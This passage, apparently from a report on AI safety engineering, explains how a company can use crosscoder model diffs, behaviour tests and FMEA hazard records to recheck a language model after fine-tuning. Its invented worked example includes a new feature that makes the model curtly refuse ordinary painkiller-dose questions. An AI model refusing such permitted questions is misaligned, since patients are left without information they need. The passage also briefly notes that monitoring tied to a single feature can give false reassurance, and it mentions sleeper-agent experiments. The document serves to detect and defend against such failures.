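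For the open doubts, Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as a failed test, is a reason to believe the claim is false. An undercutting defeater, such as a gap in the test prompts, only weakens the support for the claim. After an update, a rebutted claim requires a fix to the product, while an undercut claim requires more evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a counter-case to refute the claim. For this record, a second analyst could spend a day trying to get the new version to explain how to poison someone.

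### What to do after each kind of diff result

The analyst first has to place the feature in one of the categories below.

| Result of the diff | How to recognise it | What to do with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and aligned | The decoder vectors have similar lengths and directions, and the record's prompts activate the feature about as strongly in both versions | Carry it over provisionally |
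| Shared but realigned | Both versions use the feature, but its direction, strength or triggering inputs have changed | Reopen it and look for new situations that activate the feature |
| New only | The feature passes the checks for a new feature | Create a record if its label or a steering experiment suggests harm; otherwise note why not |
| Old only | The crosscoder uses the feature to rebuild only the old version | Reopen it, starting with safeguards |
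| Unmatched | The new dictionary has no feature like the stored one | Mark the feature "untraced" and judge the hazard by behaviour alone |
| Unexplained remainder | The versions differ in ways that no feature accounts for | Keep all general regression tests; if the remainder exceeds a limit set in advance, carry nothing over |

When a company carries a record over provisionally, it keeps the analysis of causes, effects and controls, and the prompts that people wrote and checked. It still repeats the behaviour test and the removal experiment before release, and reopens the record if either gives a clearly different result. A computer can do most of this repetition, so carrying the record over mainly saves time for the clinicians and engineers who wrote it.

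Under this rule, the company can use a diff to reopen a hazard record but never to close one. The Blue Guide would let the company skip tests on aspects the update didn't affect, but a diff can't establish which aspects those are unless its miss rate is known.

### A worked example: updating a refusal feature

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company fine-tunes version 2 for brevity and calls the result version 3. The analyst trains a crosscoder on both versions and first checks the unexplained remainder. Before the analysis, the company had required the features to close at least 75% of the gap between the two versions' predictions. They close 80% of it over the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 60% over whole answers. Refusals usually begin in the first few words, so records about them remain eligible to carry over. Records about anything that normally comes later in the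 answer must be reopened.

The analyst then searches for the features in two existing records and examines a new-only feature that looks relevant to refusal.

| | Request for harmful instructions | The person asking may be in danger | One-sentence refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in SAE D2 | 812 | 1,490 | None |
| Number in the crosscoder | 5,046 | 233 | 9,871 |
| Cosine of stored vector with old decoder vector | 0.98 | 0.97 | – |
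| Cosine of stored vector with new decoder vector | 0.95 | 0.56 | – |
| Relative decoder norm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Average activation in D2, version 2 → 3 | 6.1 → 6.0 | 4.8 → 2.9 | – |
| Behaviour test, version 2 → 3 | Answers 2 → 3 of 400 harmful requests | Gives a crisis number in 376 → 262 of 400 cases | Refuses 6 → 27 of 300 ordinary dose questions |
| Decision | Carry over provisionally | Reopen | Create |

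The first cosine shows whether the crosscoder has learned the stored feature, and the second shows whether the feature's direction has changed in version 3. The analyst compares version 3 with the stored vector because small rotations can add up. If the cosine between the feature's old and new directions is 0.95 for each of two updates, the cosine between its first and last directions can be as low as 2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805.

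The feature for harmful instructions is shared and aligned. Version 3 answered 3 of the 400 harmful requests, so the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 1.9%, just under the 2% limit. With the feature removed, version 3 refused 258 requests, close to the 251 in version 2. The company keeps the record and changes its status to "carried over to version 3, provisional". The doubt about requests disguised as fiction remains unresolved.

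The second feature should lead the model to add a crisis number when the person asking may be in danger. Its direction has changed and it is less active. The record would have been reopened anyway, because the number normally comes at the end of an answer, where the crosscoder explains too little. In the test, version 3 often leaves the number out. The company could add training examples that include it, or have the application add it automatically.

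Feature 9,871 has no record. When the analyst adds the feature to the model while the model reads an ordinary question about a painkiller dose, the model refuses in one sentence. The analyst writes 300 such questions and finds that refusals have risen from 2% to 9%. The new record lists the failure mode as "refuses an ordinary dose question" and the effect as a patient guessing the dose or going without the medicine.

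Most of the safety benefit here came from the behaviour tests. The company would have found the missing crisis number by rerunning an old test. The third record came from the diff, because nobody had thought to test for curt refusals of ordinary questions. Comparing the two versions' answers might have found those refusals too, since they occurred in 9% of dose questions. The diff would be harder to replace if the new failure were rare.

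### Unchanged features with changed effects

A component can start to fail because something around it has changed. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider recalibrates the first system on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then become less reliable, even though nobody has modified the second system and the update followed a plan declared in advance.

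In a language model, later layers depend on features in a similar way. Fine-tuning can leave feature 812 intact at layer 13 but change what later layers do with it. The spatial features that Batra and colleagues studied may be an example, since removing them did more damage after instruction tuning.

The removal experiment is the best safeguard. Suppose that, with feature 812 removed, version 3 still refused 395 of the 400 requests instead of 258. The model would pass its behaviour test, but something else would now be producing most of the refusals. The record's explanation would be wrong, and any monitoring based on feature 812 might give false reassurance. The record should be reopened even though no failure has occurred.

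This reply works only for the prompts the company tests. A later layer might treat the feature differently in long conversations or in another language. For serious hazards, the test should cover those conditions, and the analyst could train a second crosscoder near the end of the network.

### Existing directions with new hazards

The hazard may also lie in an existing feature that has no record, like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. An analyst who reviewed only existing records and features found only in the new version would miss it.

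One remedy is to write records for dormant hazards before any update. The analyst steers the old version with each feature in its dictionary, has a language model grade the answers, and writes a record for every feature that produces harmful ones. A dictionary of 16,384 features requires 327,680 answers at 20 per feature, which is feasible for a small model. The analyst then tracks the recorded features after each update and reopens the record of any whose activation rises above the noise band.

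Steering will produce some misleading records, which waste time but do no harm. More seriously, the list omits any dangerous direction that the dictionary does not represent as a single feature, so inactivity across the listed features is not evidence that an update is safe.

### Features that vanish

If the ambulance feature is old-only or unmatched, the new version may still represent the same concept through other features, so the company could wrongly conclude that the model has lost it. It would be more dangerous for the company to close the record on harmful advice because the feature for it has vanished from the dictionary, when the model still gives the advice.

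A record can refer to a group of features to make this less likely, as the sleeper-agent experiments suggested. To look for a vanished feature, the analyst can select *k* features that are active on the record's prompts in the new version and calculate how much of the stored vector lies in the space they span:

share = ‖projection of d(stored) onto the space‖² / ‖d(stored)‖²

In a residual stream with 2,000 coordinates, a random vector would have an average share of *k*/2,000 for *k* features, or 1% for 20 features. A share of 70% would be good evidence that the direction survives, split across several features. The analyst must choose the features by their activity, because searching thousands of features for the closest directions would raise the share even for a random vector.

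Even a high share does not show whether the group still has the same effect, so the analyst should remove the whole group and repeat the behaviour test. The record is identified by its failure mode, so it stays open even if the search finds nothing. In that case, the company relies instead on testing whether the model gives the harmful advice. If these tests find no harm either, the status becomes "not observed in version 3".

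### Hazards from combinations

FMEA examines one failure at a time, but two features can be harmless separately and dangerous together. In the brevity update, the company wanted the "keep the answer short" feature, and the "tells the user to call an ambulance" feature may be unchanged. But when a user asks about chest pain, keeping the answer short may leave no room for the advice to call an ambulance. Neither feature's row in the table would describe a failure. The hospital has the same problem on a larger scale, as Schnurr points out, because its overall risk can change without a substantial modification to any single system.

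The company cannot test every combination of features, because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. But it can test only the pairs that combine a feature from a hazard record with one that the update added or changed. With 30 hazard features and 134 new or changed ones, there are 4,020 such pairs. For each pair, the analyst adds the new or changed feature while running the hazard record's prompts and checks whether the expected behaviour disappears. At 20 answers per pair, the test requires 80,400 answers.

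That search would probably catch the conflict between brevity and the ambulance instruction, but it omits combinations of three or more features and pairs in which neither feature has a record. Engineers usually supplement FMEA with a fault tree, which they build backwards from the accident. The company can do the same, starting from "a person with chest pain does not call an ambulance" and listing what could cause it: a short answer, a misunderstood symptom, a refusal or a filter that removes part of the text. It can then test the complete product on conversations that combine these conditions, including any that no feature in the dictionary represents.
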